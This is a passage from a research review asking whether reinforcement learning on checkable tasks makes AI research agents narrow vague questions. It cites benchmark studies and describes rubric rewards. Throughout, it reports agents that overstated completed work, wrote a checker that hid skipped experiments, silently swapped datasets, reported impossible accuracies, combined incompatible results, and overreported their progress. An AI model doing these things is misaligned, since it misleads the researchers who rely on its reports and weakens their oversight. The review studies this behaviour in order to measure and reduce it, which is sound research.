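Kirgis and colleagues plan further shadow evaluations with newer models. A similar test has already included several such models. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, for unpublished ways to follow up their own papers. The researchers gave 15 of these directions to nine agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The scientists specified what a successful paper must contain, and an AI judge checked the submissions against those conditions,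 so this isn't strictly a shadow evaluation.

None of the 135 submissions met every condition. The researchers also read the logs of 64 randomly chosen runs. In 21 of them, the agent reduced the scope of the work without permission, by running fewer experiments, making an easier comparison or adopting a narrower objective. In 34, the agent recognised that it hadn't met a requirement but documented the shortfall or carried on with a weaker solution. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers relaunched them up to five times if their work was incomplete, so lack of time can't explain most of this.

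These counts are the best evidence so far of how common the behaviour is, but they cover more than narrowing a question. Running three experiments instead of five, for example, reduces the scope without changing the research question. The agents also knew all the conditions from the start. About half of the directions were exploratory, letting the agent choose which experiment would answer the question, but even these had explicit conditions for success. The audit is therefore stronger evidence that agents fall short of stated requirements than that they choose checkable versions of vague goals.

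One example comes close to the habit the argument describes. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. The agent then wrote a checker based on the program's list of runs instead of the original plan, so the checker reported that all 41 runs were complete although four planned experiments had never started. Later reviews relied on this result. The agent had replaced the question of whether it had carried out its plan with the question of whether it had finished the listed runs.

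Lee and colleagues also found Opus 4.8 less honest than Kirgis and colleagues did. According to the AI judge, 9 of its 15 papers claimed work that the agent hadn't completed. The results may differ partly because Kirgis and colleagues told their main agent to double-check its subagents. They also had only two main runs, so they could have missed a common problem. GPT-6 Astra made such a claim in only one of its 15 papers, so newer models may be getting better at reporting what they did, even though none of them met all the scientific requirements.

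Agents can also narrow a question openly, especially when their instructions push them to. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) let GPT-6.1 Sol choose its own questions about social problems and reported all five runs. In one resulting paper, the agent used satellite data to match wetlands with similar flooding patterns. It measured success by agreement with the labels in a public inventory, and stated that this wasn't the same as measuring water in the field. Its first draft claimed that the satellite data improved the matching, but it withdrew the claim after an AI reviewer pointed out that shuffled data had produced changes just as large. The agent disclosed its stand-in measure and revised its conclusion, as operationalisation requires.

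But Fujimura instructed the agent to revise or discard any question that relied on AI judgements it couldn't check against public data, so the preference for checkable questions was at least partly a human choice. The wording of earlier versions of the instructions may also have influenced which topics the agent chose. When Fujimura set the field to computer science, 7 of one run's 15 candidate questions concerned compression, storage, caching or duplicate data, which resembled the limits the agent was working under. In the next version, Fujimura removed the field and added a sentence suggesting problems in society, and 14 of 15 candidates addressed such problems. Other parts of the instructions changed too, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. The order to produce a NeurIPS-quality paper may have similarly shaped Kirgis and colleagues' runs. Repeating those runs with permission to report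 "no answer yet" would show how much.

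## Benchmark tests of how agents choose data, metrics and methods

The Personas agent picked five convenient traits in a single run, so it is hard to know whether it would do so again. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, gave two automated research systems similar choices hundreds of times and counted what they chose. One system preferred easier datasets, and both sometimes replaced the supplied data without saying so in their papers. These results support link 3 only in part, because nearly all the options were easy to check. The tests could therefore detect a preference for convenient work but not for checkable questions.

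The systems were Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source programs that use language models to plan experiments, run them and write the paper. Luo and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to write the code in The AI Scientist v2. The rates therefore describe systems from 2025, and newer agents may behave differently.

### Easier datasets or more common ones

Researchers often test a new method on a dataset that is easy and widely used. An AI system that does the same may be seeking a high score or just following custom. To distinguish between these motives, Luo and colleagues invented a task that no system could have seen before. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, which is accepted if it satisfies a hidden rule, such as having exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol.

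The researchers made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them random five-letter names and shuffled their order in every run. The datasets were new, so none was more popular than another. The system had to choose four. The only clue to difficulty was a "best previous score" for each dataset, which the researchers made up and set higher for the easier ones. In a control condition, they removed the scores, which left the system no way to find the easy datasets.

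The AI Scientist v2 chose datasets from the easiest of five difficulty levels 47% of the time when it could see earlier methods' scores and 18% of the time when it couldn't. An even spread would be 20%. Seeing the scores therefore caused the preference, and the datasets' popularity can't explain it. It is less clear why the system favored high scores. A dataset on which earlier methods did well leaves little room for improvement, so a system trying to beat earlier work should have chosen harder ones. It may have been aiming for a high absolute score, or treating a high score as a sign of a well-made dataset. The system named its datasets in only about a third of its 1,000 proposals per condition.

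Agent Laboratory usually chose datasets by their position on the list. It took the first four in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, and removing the scores hardly changed this (80%). This is a poor way to choose data, but it is unrelated to how easy or checkable the data are.

### Replaced data and metrics

The second test checked for systems that train on the test data. Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random. If 30% of the test labels are wrong, even a program that finds the true rule will match only about 70% of them, so a score well above 70% means something has gone wrong.

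Neither system looked at the test data during training, but both sometimes didn't use the dataset as supplied. In 2 of 20 runs, Agent Laboratory used only part of the dataset or made up a new one, and neither of the resulting papers disclosed this. The AI Scientist v2 did something similar in 5 of 20 runs, and its papers sometimes didn't disclose the change. Four of those five runs reported accuracies between 97% and 100%, which were impossible on the supplied data.

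Where the paper did not disclose the replacement data, this is substitution, because readers would assume that the results came from the supplied data. Agent Laboratory logged faster training or prototyping as its reason for making up a dataset. Luo and colleagues suspect that the systems' internal feedback favours quick routes to high performance. The replacement data were no easier to check than the originals, so a preference for speed and better scores explains the choice at least as well as a preference for checkable answers.

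For the third test, the researchers invented two equally reasonable metrics. One gives more weight to rows with many kinds of shape and the other to rows with many colours. Suppose a program correctly classifies a row with four kinds of shape and gets a row with one kind wrong. Its plain accuracy is 50%, but its shape-weighted accuracy is 4/5, or 80%. The researchers corrupted selected labels to push one metric below the other, then checked whether the systems reported only the higher one.

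They found no sign of this. When the prompt listed the shape metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the shape metric was the less flattering one. When the colour metric came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported both in 22 of 40 runs, but in 16 it reported neither and instead used training loss, the F1 score or a measure of its own. These 16 runs matter most here because a system that drops a metric named in its instructions can hardly be relied on to choose a good one when the instructions name none.

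### Selecting results afterwards

Both systems also have a scoring step that compares finished experiments and picks one to develop or report. This step should ignore test results, because picking the best of many test scores makes a method look better than it is. Luo and colleagues gave each system five experiments ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test ranking and had each system choose again, with 200 trials per condition.

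| Share of trials in which the system picked | Original scores | Test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2: best on training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2: worst on training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The test scores clearly influenced both systems. Luo and colleagues call the scoring step a reward function, but it only chooses between experiments and doesn't train the model. A developer could remove the bias by hiding the test scores from that step, so this pitfall is better evidence about the surrounding program than about a habit learned in RL.

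A reader of the finished paper would rarely notice these problems. When Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect them from the paper alone, it was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time but raised a false alarm on 30% of the clean projects. A count of substitution based only on finished papers would therefore probably be too low.

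### Fixed questions with a free choice of method

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents more freedom to choose the method but did not let them choose the question. It took five award-winning or highlighted conference papers from 2025 and kept each paper's data, evaluation code and baselines, but removed its new method. The agent had to invent its own method that beat the baselines. Each run was limited to 12 hours and $10 of model use.

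An agent based on GPT-5 beat the strongest baseline in 1 of 15 runs. It completed 26.5% of the 39 sub-tasks, most of which apply the method to another dataset or setting. The task in the successful run was to explain a model's predictions from time series. The agent scored 0.589 on the first of two metrics, compared with 0.463 for the published method. On the second it scored 0.525, below both the published method (0.602) and the baseline (0.573). Averaging the ratios of the agent's scores to the published method's puts the agent 7% ahead.

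The agents chose from a narrow range of methods. One task was to teach a model new categories without making it forget old ones. In more than 20 runs, every method combined small add-on weight matrices with a penalty for changing whatever had mattered for earlier categories, though each had a different name. On a task about text from materials science, the published solution involved collecting thousands of documents and building a new dataset, but the agents always wrote pattern-matching rules. Garikaparthi and colleagues think the baseline code given to the agents often influenced these choices. The agents' ideas were similar to one another, like those of Si and colleagues' trained model, but this study did not train the agents.

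Agents also trusted weak ideas for too long. They often skipped basic checks, such as reproducing the baseline, and blamed bad results on settings or short training runs. In one reinforcement learning task, the agent said its pipeline was in a "strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395. An agent that treats every bad result as a tuning problem will also struggle to notice that it has chosen a bad measure.

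In a separate test, Claude Code produced a clear case of substitution on a task that required matching images with captions in both directions. One configuration found the right caption 79.0% of the time but the right image only 0.1% of the time, and another did the reverse. The agent reported the two good numbers as the results of a single method. Garikaparthi and colleagues discarded the result.

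Another experiment suggests that the low success rate came mostly from the agent's difficulty in making ideas work, including good ones, rather than from its narrow choice of methods. The researchers told the agent the main idea of the published method and ran each task again. On the materials task, it reached 83% of the published score, compared with 49% for its best run without the hint. On the other four tasks, no run with the hint beat the best run without it.

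ResearchGym leaves out theory, proofs and analysis, which the researchers call subjective research, because judging them takes experts. A language model checked 1,387 papers for features such as objective evaluation and public code, filters reduced them to 90, and people chose the benchmark's five papers from those. This selection process, like the one for *Scientist World*, would probably have excluded the Personas question, so the benchmark can't show whether agents would have narrowed a vague goal.

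### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Software allows a more direct measurement. A project's maintainers decide which proposed code changes, called pull requests or PRs, to merge. They want changes they can merge, and the checkable version of that goal is a change that passes the tests. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, compares the two.

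Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main comparison uses changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change, although they may sometimes have guessed. Knowing could have affected their judgments, since developers surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) were less willing to accept AI-written revisions without further explanation than human-written ones, even when both had passed the automatic checks.

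Maintainers also disagree with one another, so METR included human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, and METR treats this as the maximum. If they accept 34% of a model's changes, for example, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

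The rejections closest to substitution were of changes that passed the tests without properly resolving the problem. Other rejected changes broke unrelated code. Some fixed the problem in a style the project doesn't use, which answers the original question, though badly. Reviewers also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that had passed the same tests. METR warns against comparing agents and humans directly, because human developers normally revise their work after feedback and the agents had only one attempt.

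METR's first comparison, *Research Update* (2025), had a worse result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks, but METR's own staff reviewed 15 of its changes and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation, but only one got the core function wrong. The tasks were larger than those in the later study, with human solutions averaging over 500 lines compared with 17. The agent never saw the tests, so it could not have tailored its code to them.

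Security patches show the difference between the two goals more clearly. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a Northwestern University study of 112 real bugs. The newest Claude model tested stopped the crash about 90% of the time, but only about 61% of its patches passed the tests that maintainers had written for the real fix. In one PHP example, a patch raises an error whenever the input looks unusual. This meets the narrower goal of stopping that input from crashing the program, but it doesn't remove the flaw and also blocks calls that PHP should handle.

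Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that this may happen when tests are written for one particular change. In the Northwestern study, a correct patch failed because the agent's own test conflicted with the maintainers' test file. METR found only one such false rejection among 27 problems, so false rejections are unlikely to explain much of the gap it reported.

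Newer models still stop too early. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), whose tests include Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, finds that agents typically finish once the public tests or their own tests pass. On a web page layout task, Fable 5.1 passed every public test but sized one kind of element incorrectly. Only two public tests covered that kind of element, compared with 22 hidden ones. An agent's own tests don't help much if it has misread the specification, because they contain the same misreading. Successful runs more often compared the output with an independent source. Within the same task and model, failed sessions lasted about as long as successful ones, so lack of time was probably not the main cause of failure.

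Opus 5.5 reported a shortfall in 68% of its failed steps and Fable 5.1 in 52%, while no other model exceeded 37%. Failures with a reported shortfall are incomplete work rather than substitution.

### Does the gap come from RLVR?

METR's 2025 post suggests that RLVR may lead agents to do better on tasks that a program can grade, but neither the post nor the 2026 note tests this. The note doesn't discuss RLVR, and suggests that better prompting could fix many of the remaining problems. The 2025 explanation could also be true without RLVR teaching agents to narrow research questions. For example, a model may write poor documentation because training never rewarded good documentation, without having any tendency to replace one question with another.

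If RLVR causes the gap and newer models have had more of it, the gap should grow from one model to the next. METR found that acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5. Among only the models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The models also differ in much more than their RL training, so even a clear trend would be hard to attribute to RLVR.

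The gap might slow developers down in practice, which would bear on link 4. METR found earlier that experienced developers took about 20% longer when they used AI tools from early 2025, and it suggested that time spent fixing code that merely passes tests was part of the reason. But *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's newer data are unreliable, mainly because many developers now refuse to work without AI. The earlier result therefore applies only to early-2025 tools and can't show how much the gap slows developers today.

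Unlike the case reports, these counts can show how often some kinds of substitution occur, such as undisclosed changes of dataset. But none of the studies compares the same model with and without RLVR. Luo and colleagues' dataset test could be adapted to do this with fairly little work, because it needs only written proposals, not experiments. A researcher could add some measures that only a human reader could score, and give the test to the versions of Tülu 3 from before and after RLVR.

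## Evidence against the claim: transfer, other causes and the human comparison

Even if agents do narrow research questions, RLVR may not be the cause. Agents' training includes more than checkable tasks, and RLVR often makes models better at open-ended tasks. Pre-training, preference training and agents' instructions could also cause narrowing, and human scientists narrow their questions without RLVR. The other possible causes are the most serious problem for the claim about RLVR, because no existing study rules them out.

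### What developers train on

The agents in the case reports mostly ran on closed models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Their developers don't publish how much of the training uses verifiers, so the evidence for link 1 comes from open models, which may be trained differently.

*K2-Horizon* gives an unusually detailed recipe. Its developers used RL to train five separate specialists from their largest model and then merged the specialists' weights. For three of them, judge models decided at least part of the reward:

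| Specialist | Task | What determines the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Answer a question by searching the web | A judge model compares the answer with a known one |
| Tool use | Carry out requests in software connected to a database | Programs check the final state of the database, and a judge model makes further checks |
| Knowledge work | Produce documents and other files | A judge model compares the files with the task's criteria |

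One of the other two specialists covered reasoning problems, mainly in mathematics, science, logic and coding, and the other covered instruction following combined with abstention. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as further signs that developers use rubrics and judge models alongside programs in large-scale training.

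The K2 recipe weakens one possible explanation of narrowing, that models stop asking questions because RLVR never rewards them for asking. Some of the tool-use tasks include a simulated user who answers the agent's questions and supplies missing details, and the developers also trained abstention directly. Supervised fine-tuning took 8.6 of the 13.3 days of post-training and RL took 4.7, so a habit in the finished model could easily come from the demonstrations it imitated.

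A defender of link 1 can reply that the type of question matters more than the type of grader. A judge model that compares a search result with a known answer does much the same job as a program would. The knowledge-work tasks leave more freedom, but their criteria are also fixed. The agent doesn't have to decide what would count as an answer in any of the three. So link 1 probably holds for K2-Horizon if it means training on well-defined questions, but not if it means training that only programs grade. For closed models, link 1 is still a guess, though a reasonable one.

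### Does RL on checkable tasks harm open-ended ones?

If RLVR taught a narrow way of working that spread to everything else, trained models should get worse at other tasks. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found the opposite. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems alone, in one case with GRPO and a reward for correct answers, and in the other by imitating a larger model's worked solutions. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a conversation, the average rose from 45.7% to 53.2% after RL. After imitation it fell to 21.1% or 29.0%, depending on which style of solution the model copied. RL also raised the average on four other reasoning tests, including coding and planning, from 30% to 51%. (The paper prints 60%, but its individual scores average 51%.)

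This is good evidence that RL on mathematics needn't damage a model's other skills, but weak evidence about open-ended tasks, because Huan and colleagues scored every test by accuracy. The gain on the four tests that need little reasoning is also uneven. The paper measures transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain on mathematics, which gives 29% for these tests. About 88% of that figure comes from a single test of conversational questions, on which the untrained model scored only 10%. On instructions with testable constraints, the score rose only from 69.2% to 70.0%.

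Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested open-ended replies directly. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on sets of 5,000 prompts, varying the type of prompt and the type of reward separately. The reward came either from a verifier, which checked only the final answer, or from a reward model, which was trained on human preferences and scored the whole reply without access to a correct answer. Another model then judged the trained models' replies to open-ended requests against those of a reference model on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

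| Training prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Questions from many subjects, verifier | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Questions from many subjects, reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

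RLVR on mathematics made the model much better at chat, although nothing in the reward measured chat. Under the multitask incentive model, one would expect training to neglect unmeasured qualities, but here they improved. They still improved much less than when a reward model scored them. Even with the same questions from many subjects, replacing the verifier with a reward model added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower scores throughout but also scored the chat-trained model well above the two trained with verifiers.

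These models had not been trained as assistants before the experiment, so much of the improvement may come from learning to give a complete reply at all. Yin and colleagues' two-stage training runs are more relevant to today's agents because they applied RLVR to a model that had already learned to chat. RLVR on mathematics lowered that model's AlpacaEval score from 61.2% to 52.2% but left its Arena-Hard score about the same. RLVR on questions from many subjects hardly changed either score. So RLVR can weaken a skill a model already has, but the loss appeared on only one of the two benchmarks, and training on a wider range of subjects mostly prevented it.

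### Using checkable tasks to train for open-ended ones

Some researchers train models on checkable tasks to improve them at tasks that nobody can check. If this works, the training method itself can't be the reason a model narrows its goals.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called RLLM, in which the checkable task is judging answers. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model to judge a much smaller model's answers to mathematics problems, giving it a reward of 1 when its verdict matched a stronger model's. They then used this judge, without giving it the correct answers, to train the small model on 3,000 problems whose answers a simple program can't check. The small model's average score on five mathematics competitions rose from 35.2% to 43.4%, compared with 39.6% after ordinary RLVR on easily checked problems.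 Its score on physics problems rose from 15.6% to 18.8%.

The RLLM experiments don't show that learning to judge mathematics makes a model better at judging open-ended work, although the method seems to offer a route from checkable tasks to open-ended ones. For chat, Aggarwal and colleagues didn't use the judge they had trained. The small model judged pairs of its own replies, guided only by a prompt. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 37.5% to 43.9%, about the same as with a standard reward model (43.0%). This result shows only that a model's own judgements can improve its chat.

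Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditable-Choice Reframing Unlocks RL-Based Verification for Open-Ended Tasks*, turned writing and other open-ended requests into questions where a model earned a reward for picking whichever of two replies an existing dataset labelled as better. These questions made up half of the model's training. In the other half, it wrote replies and a reward model scored them. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 32.7 to 38.7, although AlpacaEval alone accounts for about half of the increase. Training on the same requests with only the reward model's scores raised the average to just 34.9. Practice at choosing between finished replies therefore seems to have helped the model write its own.

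Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, go further and make the open-ended task part of a game. Five copies of a model each summarise a report, but one of them, the spy, gets a version with 20% of the text hidden. All five then read the summaries and vote on which one the spy wrote. A voter earns 1 for a correct vote, which a program can check because it chose the spy. A writer loses reward for attracting suspicion:

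spy's reward = −β(m_s − m̄)

other writer's reward = (β/4)(m_s − m̄) − λ(m − m̄)

Here m_s is the number of votes against the spy, m is the number against the writer in question, and m̄ is the average number against the four writers who saw everything. β sets the strength of the contest with the spy, and λ sets the strength of the contest among the others. Suppose the spy gets three votes, two other writers get one each and the remaining two get none. If β and λ are both 1, the spy receives −2.5, the writers with one vote receive 0.125 and those with none receive 1.125. Training then adjusts for the spy's disadvantage, so a spy who writes unusually well for a spy is still rewarded.

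The people who designed the training did the operationalisation themselves, replacing the goal of a good summary with the goal of a summary that doesn't look as if its writer missed something. To support this stand-in, they compared the votes with GPT-4o's quality rankings over 100 games for each of two tasks, and lower-quality outputs attracted more votes. The replacement evidently worked when they evaluated the results on the original task. On government reports, the overlap of Qwen3-4B's summaries with reference summaries (the ROUGE-L score) rose from 30.2 to 36.7, and GPT-4o preferred the trained model's summaries in 74.6% of comparisons. For a story-writing version of the game, ten PhD students ranked anonymous stories and preferred the trained model's to the original model's in 80% to 85% of comparisons.

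Wang and colleagues also trained a model on a mathematical version of the game, in which players write and solve problems based on a text. GPT-4o preferred this model's stories to the untrained model's only 41% of the time, and its summaries only 42% to 46% of the time. By contrast, training on summaries improved stories, and training on stories slightly improved summaries. The mathematical game rewards votes rather than correct answers, so it isn't ordinary RLVR, but the result shows that a gain in mathematics can come with worse writing, contrary to what Huan and colleagues' results might suggest.

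### What better summaries say about research questions

All of these studies use tasks with a reasonably clear goal, such as summarising a report. A model can get much better at summarising and still answer the question of whether personality has independent parts by counting formal words. A judge might even score a well-written answer to a narrower question above an awkward but honest attempt at the original. So the transfer studies refute a broad version of the claim, that RLVR makes models worse at whatever a program can't check, but they barely test the claim about narrowing.

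The spy game comes closest to testing it, because the spy sees only part of a report, and a summary that covers only the easy parts looks like the spy's. A research version could instead give one agent a narrow version of the question. All the agents would write papers, and voters would try to identify the paper that answered the narrow version. Agents could then earn reward by showing that they had dealt with the whole question. Wang and colleagues didn't try this, and it would work only if the voters could recognise a narrowed answer.

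Some evidence also suggests that the form of training questions affects how models reason. Aggarwal and colleagues wrote three sets of problems on the same scientific subjects. One set asked for mathematical objects such as equations or matrices, another for numbers, and the third for a choice from a list. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on each set. On a graduate-level science test that itself uses multiple choice, the model trained on multiple choice scored 29%, while the other two scored about 44%. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that multiple-choice training rewarded working backwards from the options instead of deriving an answer. If so, the model learned a shortcut from a feature of its training questions, and that shortcut hurt it elsewhere, as link 2 requires. But guessing also earns a reward more often on multiple-choice questions, so the lower score may instead be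 due to a worse training signal.

### Other possible causes

An agent can acquire a habit of narrowing questions in other ways, some of them unrelated to RL. Each of the following would leave different evidence.

| Possible cause | Why it might lead to narrowing | What would distinguish it from RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | Published papers mostly report limited results with clear measures | Models would narrow just as often before RLVR as after it |
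| Preference training | People may prefer replies that look complete and confident | Narrowing would increase after preference training rather than after RLVR |
| A demand for a finished paper | A narrow question is easier to finish | Agents would narrow much less if they could report "no answer yet" |
| Lost context | An agent may lose track of the original question during a long run | Narrowing would appear late, and regular reminders of the question would reduce it |
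| The program that runs the agent | Its tools, examples and checks may suit narrow tasks | The same model would narrow much less in a different program |

Even without extra RLVR, models answer questions they should challenge. In Song and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed to refuse most of one set of unanswerable problems before the training, and RLVR made such failures more common. If narrowing follows the same pattern, RLVR strengthens a tendency that has another source, as the two-readings model would predict. The claim could still hold in that case, but it would be seriously weakened if agents narrowed research questions equally often before and after RLVR.

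Pre-training should lead agents to choose measures that are common in papers, whether or not a program can check them, while RLVR should lead them to choose whatever is easy to check. The same measures usually fit both descriptions, but an experimenter could make agents choose between a common measure and an easily checked one. For the personality question, the common measure might be to ask human readers how formal a text sounds, which no program can do. The easily checked one might be to compare the sizes of the texts after compression, which is an odd way to measure formality. An agent should choose the readers if it mainly imitates papers, and compression if it mainly selects measures that are easy to check.

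The evidence on preference training is mixed. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests of Tülu 3, abstention mostly rose after preference training and fell after RLVR, the opposite of what we would expect if preference training were to blame. But Trehan and Chopra suspected that preference training made their agents declare success after obvious failures. Perhaps the two parts of substitution have different causes. An agent might choose a narrow question for one reason, and present the result as an answer to the broad question because it has learned that people like confident reports. Researchers who measure narrowing should therefore record separately which question an agent answered and which one it claimed to have answered.

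The agents in the case reports probably narrowed their questions partly because they had to produce a finished paper, which Kirgis and colleagues required even when the experiments had failed. Deadlines alone explain less, because Lee and colleagues' agents often reduced the scope of their work even without a time limit. Those agents still had to submit a paper, so nobody has yet seen what they would do if they could stop without a result.

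Lost context would explain some episodes much better than others. Claude Fable 5's faulty checker, which missed four planned experiments, is the sort of error one would expect from an agent that had lost track of its plan. But the Personas agent dropped two of its three methods early in the run, when a reminder of the question might not have helped.

The TabPFN project failed in both OpenClaw and Codex, but the model changed along with the program, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the program from that of the model. Garikaparthi and colleagues suspected that baseline code had an influence, which would be simple to test by giving the same model different starting code, or none.

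Older systems could help rule out RLVR as the cause, but they provide little evidence so far. Sakana AI released its first AI Scientist in 2024, when RLVR was much less common, and ran it on models such as GPT-4o. The system started from working experiments, including the measures, that people had prepared, so it had little opportunity to narrow an open question itself. Older models might also be too weak to carry out a whole project. In a fairer comparison, old and new models would write only a research plan, and researchers who didn't know which model wrote each plan would judge whether it still addressed the original question. Even then, the old and new models would differ in far more than their RL training.

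### Human scientists narrow their questions too

The biologist Peter Medawar called research "the art of the soluble", which became the title of his 1967 book. He thought good scientists work on the most important problems they believe they can solve. By that standard, an agent that replaces an impossible question with a manageable one may be showing good judgement, if the new question still matters and the agent discloses the change.

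In *Constructing "Do-able" Problems in Cancer Research* (1987), the sociologist Joan Fujimura described how scientists make research problems doable. (She is not the Fujimura who let GPT-6.1 Sol choose its own questions.) A problem becomes doable when the experiment, the laboratory's resources and the interests of the wider scientific world fit together. For example, even if a test for a gene works, a laboratory can't build a project on it without the necessary equipment and funding. Researchers therefore adjust their questions all the time, often for reasons unrelated to whether an answer is easy to check.

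An agent also has to fit its question to a budget and to what the prompt's writer wants, so some of its narrowing is the same ordinary work that Fujimura described. This explanation is weaker for the two agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied with OpenClaw. Both stopped with more than half of their API budget unspent, so they could have afforded to try at least some of the approaches they had dropped.

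People also may answer an easier, related question that comes to mind in place of a hard one, without noticing the switch. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick called this attribute substitution in *Representativeness Revisited* (2002). One survey they cite asked students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the past month. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but the correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first, apparently because students then used their love lives to judge their happiness.

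This is closer to substitution by agents than anything in Medawar, and it happens without any reward for checkable answers. The replacement depends on how easily it comes to mind. The number of dates is easy to check, but people also substitute feelings, as when they decide how severely to punish a company by how angry they are. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might pick up similar shortcuts, which would be another reason to expect some narrowing before RLVR.

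A count of narrowed questions therefore can't establish link 4. Narrowing by agents may still be harmful, since people have colleagues who object and can return to a neglected part of a question years later. In METR's code review, the agents' rejection rate looks much worse until one learns how many human-written changes the maintainers also rejected. The case reports have no such human comparison, so the reviewers' objections are evidence that the Personas and TabPFN papers were poor, but not that agents narrow questions more harmfully than people do.

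The greater risk may come from many agents narrowing a question in the same way. When several research groups study the personality of AI models, one may count words, another may interview the models and a third may examine their weights, so the weaknesses of one measure needn't affect the others. But Garikaparthi and colleagues' agents kept returning to the same basic method. If agents also narrow questions in the same way, they could leave large parts of a subject unexamined, even if the narrowing is sensible. An experimenter could test this by giving the same vague question to 20 agents and 20 researchers and counting how many different measures each group proposed.

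## Rubric rewards for open-ended research tasks

If verifiers push agents towards narrow questions, developers could instead reward qualities that a reader has to judge. A rubric reward uses a written list of criteria, and a judge model checks whether an output meets each one. In one test, machine-learning experts preferred the research plans of a model trained this way to the original model's 70% of the time. But a rubric is still a checkable version of a goal, and models can learn to satisfy a rubric while their answers get worse. These experiments are relevant to link 2 because they show how changing the reward changes what a model learns.

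### How criteria become a reward

For each criterion, the judge gives a score s, usually 1 if the output meets it and 0 if it doesn't. A program then combines the scores, using a weight w for the importance of each criterion:

reward = Σ w·s / Σ w

GRPO compares these rewards within a group of outputs, just as it does with a verifier's.

Suppose the model in training writes two plans for studying whether a developer can change a model's personality traits independently. The narrow plan is to fine-tune a model for each trait and count words from a list for that trait. The broader plan also includes a test of whether a model trained to be cheerful becomes less cautious, but it leaves out how many training runs are needed.

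| Criterion | Weight | Narrow plan | Broader plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a reason for its choice of traits | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Specifies the model, the data and the number of runs | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Includes a model fine-tuned on general text for comparison | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Names a measure and a statistical test | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Tests whether changing one trait alters behaviour related to the others | 5 | 0 | 1 |
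| **Reward without the last criterion** | | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| **Reward with it** | | 0.67 | 0.87 |

The last criterion checks whether the plan addresses the question as asked. Without it, the narrow plan scores 0.2 higher than the broader one, so training favours narrowing even though nobody intended that. Adding the criterion puts the narrow plan 0.2 behind, and in the two-readings model training then favours the broader plan just as strongly. The criterion also needs enough weight. If its weight were 1, the narrow plan would still score higher, 0.91 to 0.82, because the broader plan loses more for leaving out the number of runs than the narrow plan loses for failing this criterion.

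Someone also has to think of the criterion, and that person must decide what independence means before anyone has run an experiment. The open question left that decision to the agent.

### Rubrics taken from published papers

Paying experts to write thousands of rubrics is too expensive, so Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, had language models extract them from papers. For each paper, one model described the problem the paper addressed and wrote 15 criteria for a good plan, and a second model kept the best 10. This produced 6,872 training goals in machine learning, plus sets from medicine and from recent preprints in eight quantitative fields.

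One goal is to find an automated way to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Five of its ten criteria repeat requirements from the goal, such as requiring no manual work. The other five describe features the goal doesn't mention, such as learning by trial and error and a rule for when to stop revising. These presumably come from the method in the original paper, so a good plan that used a different method could lose marks.

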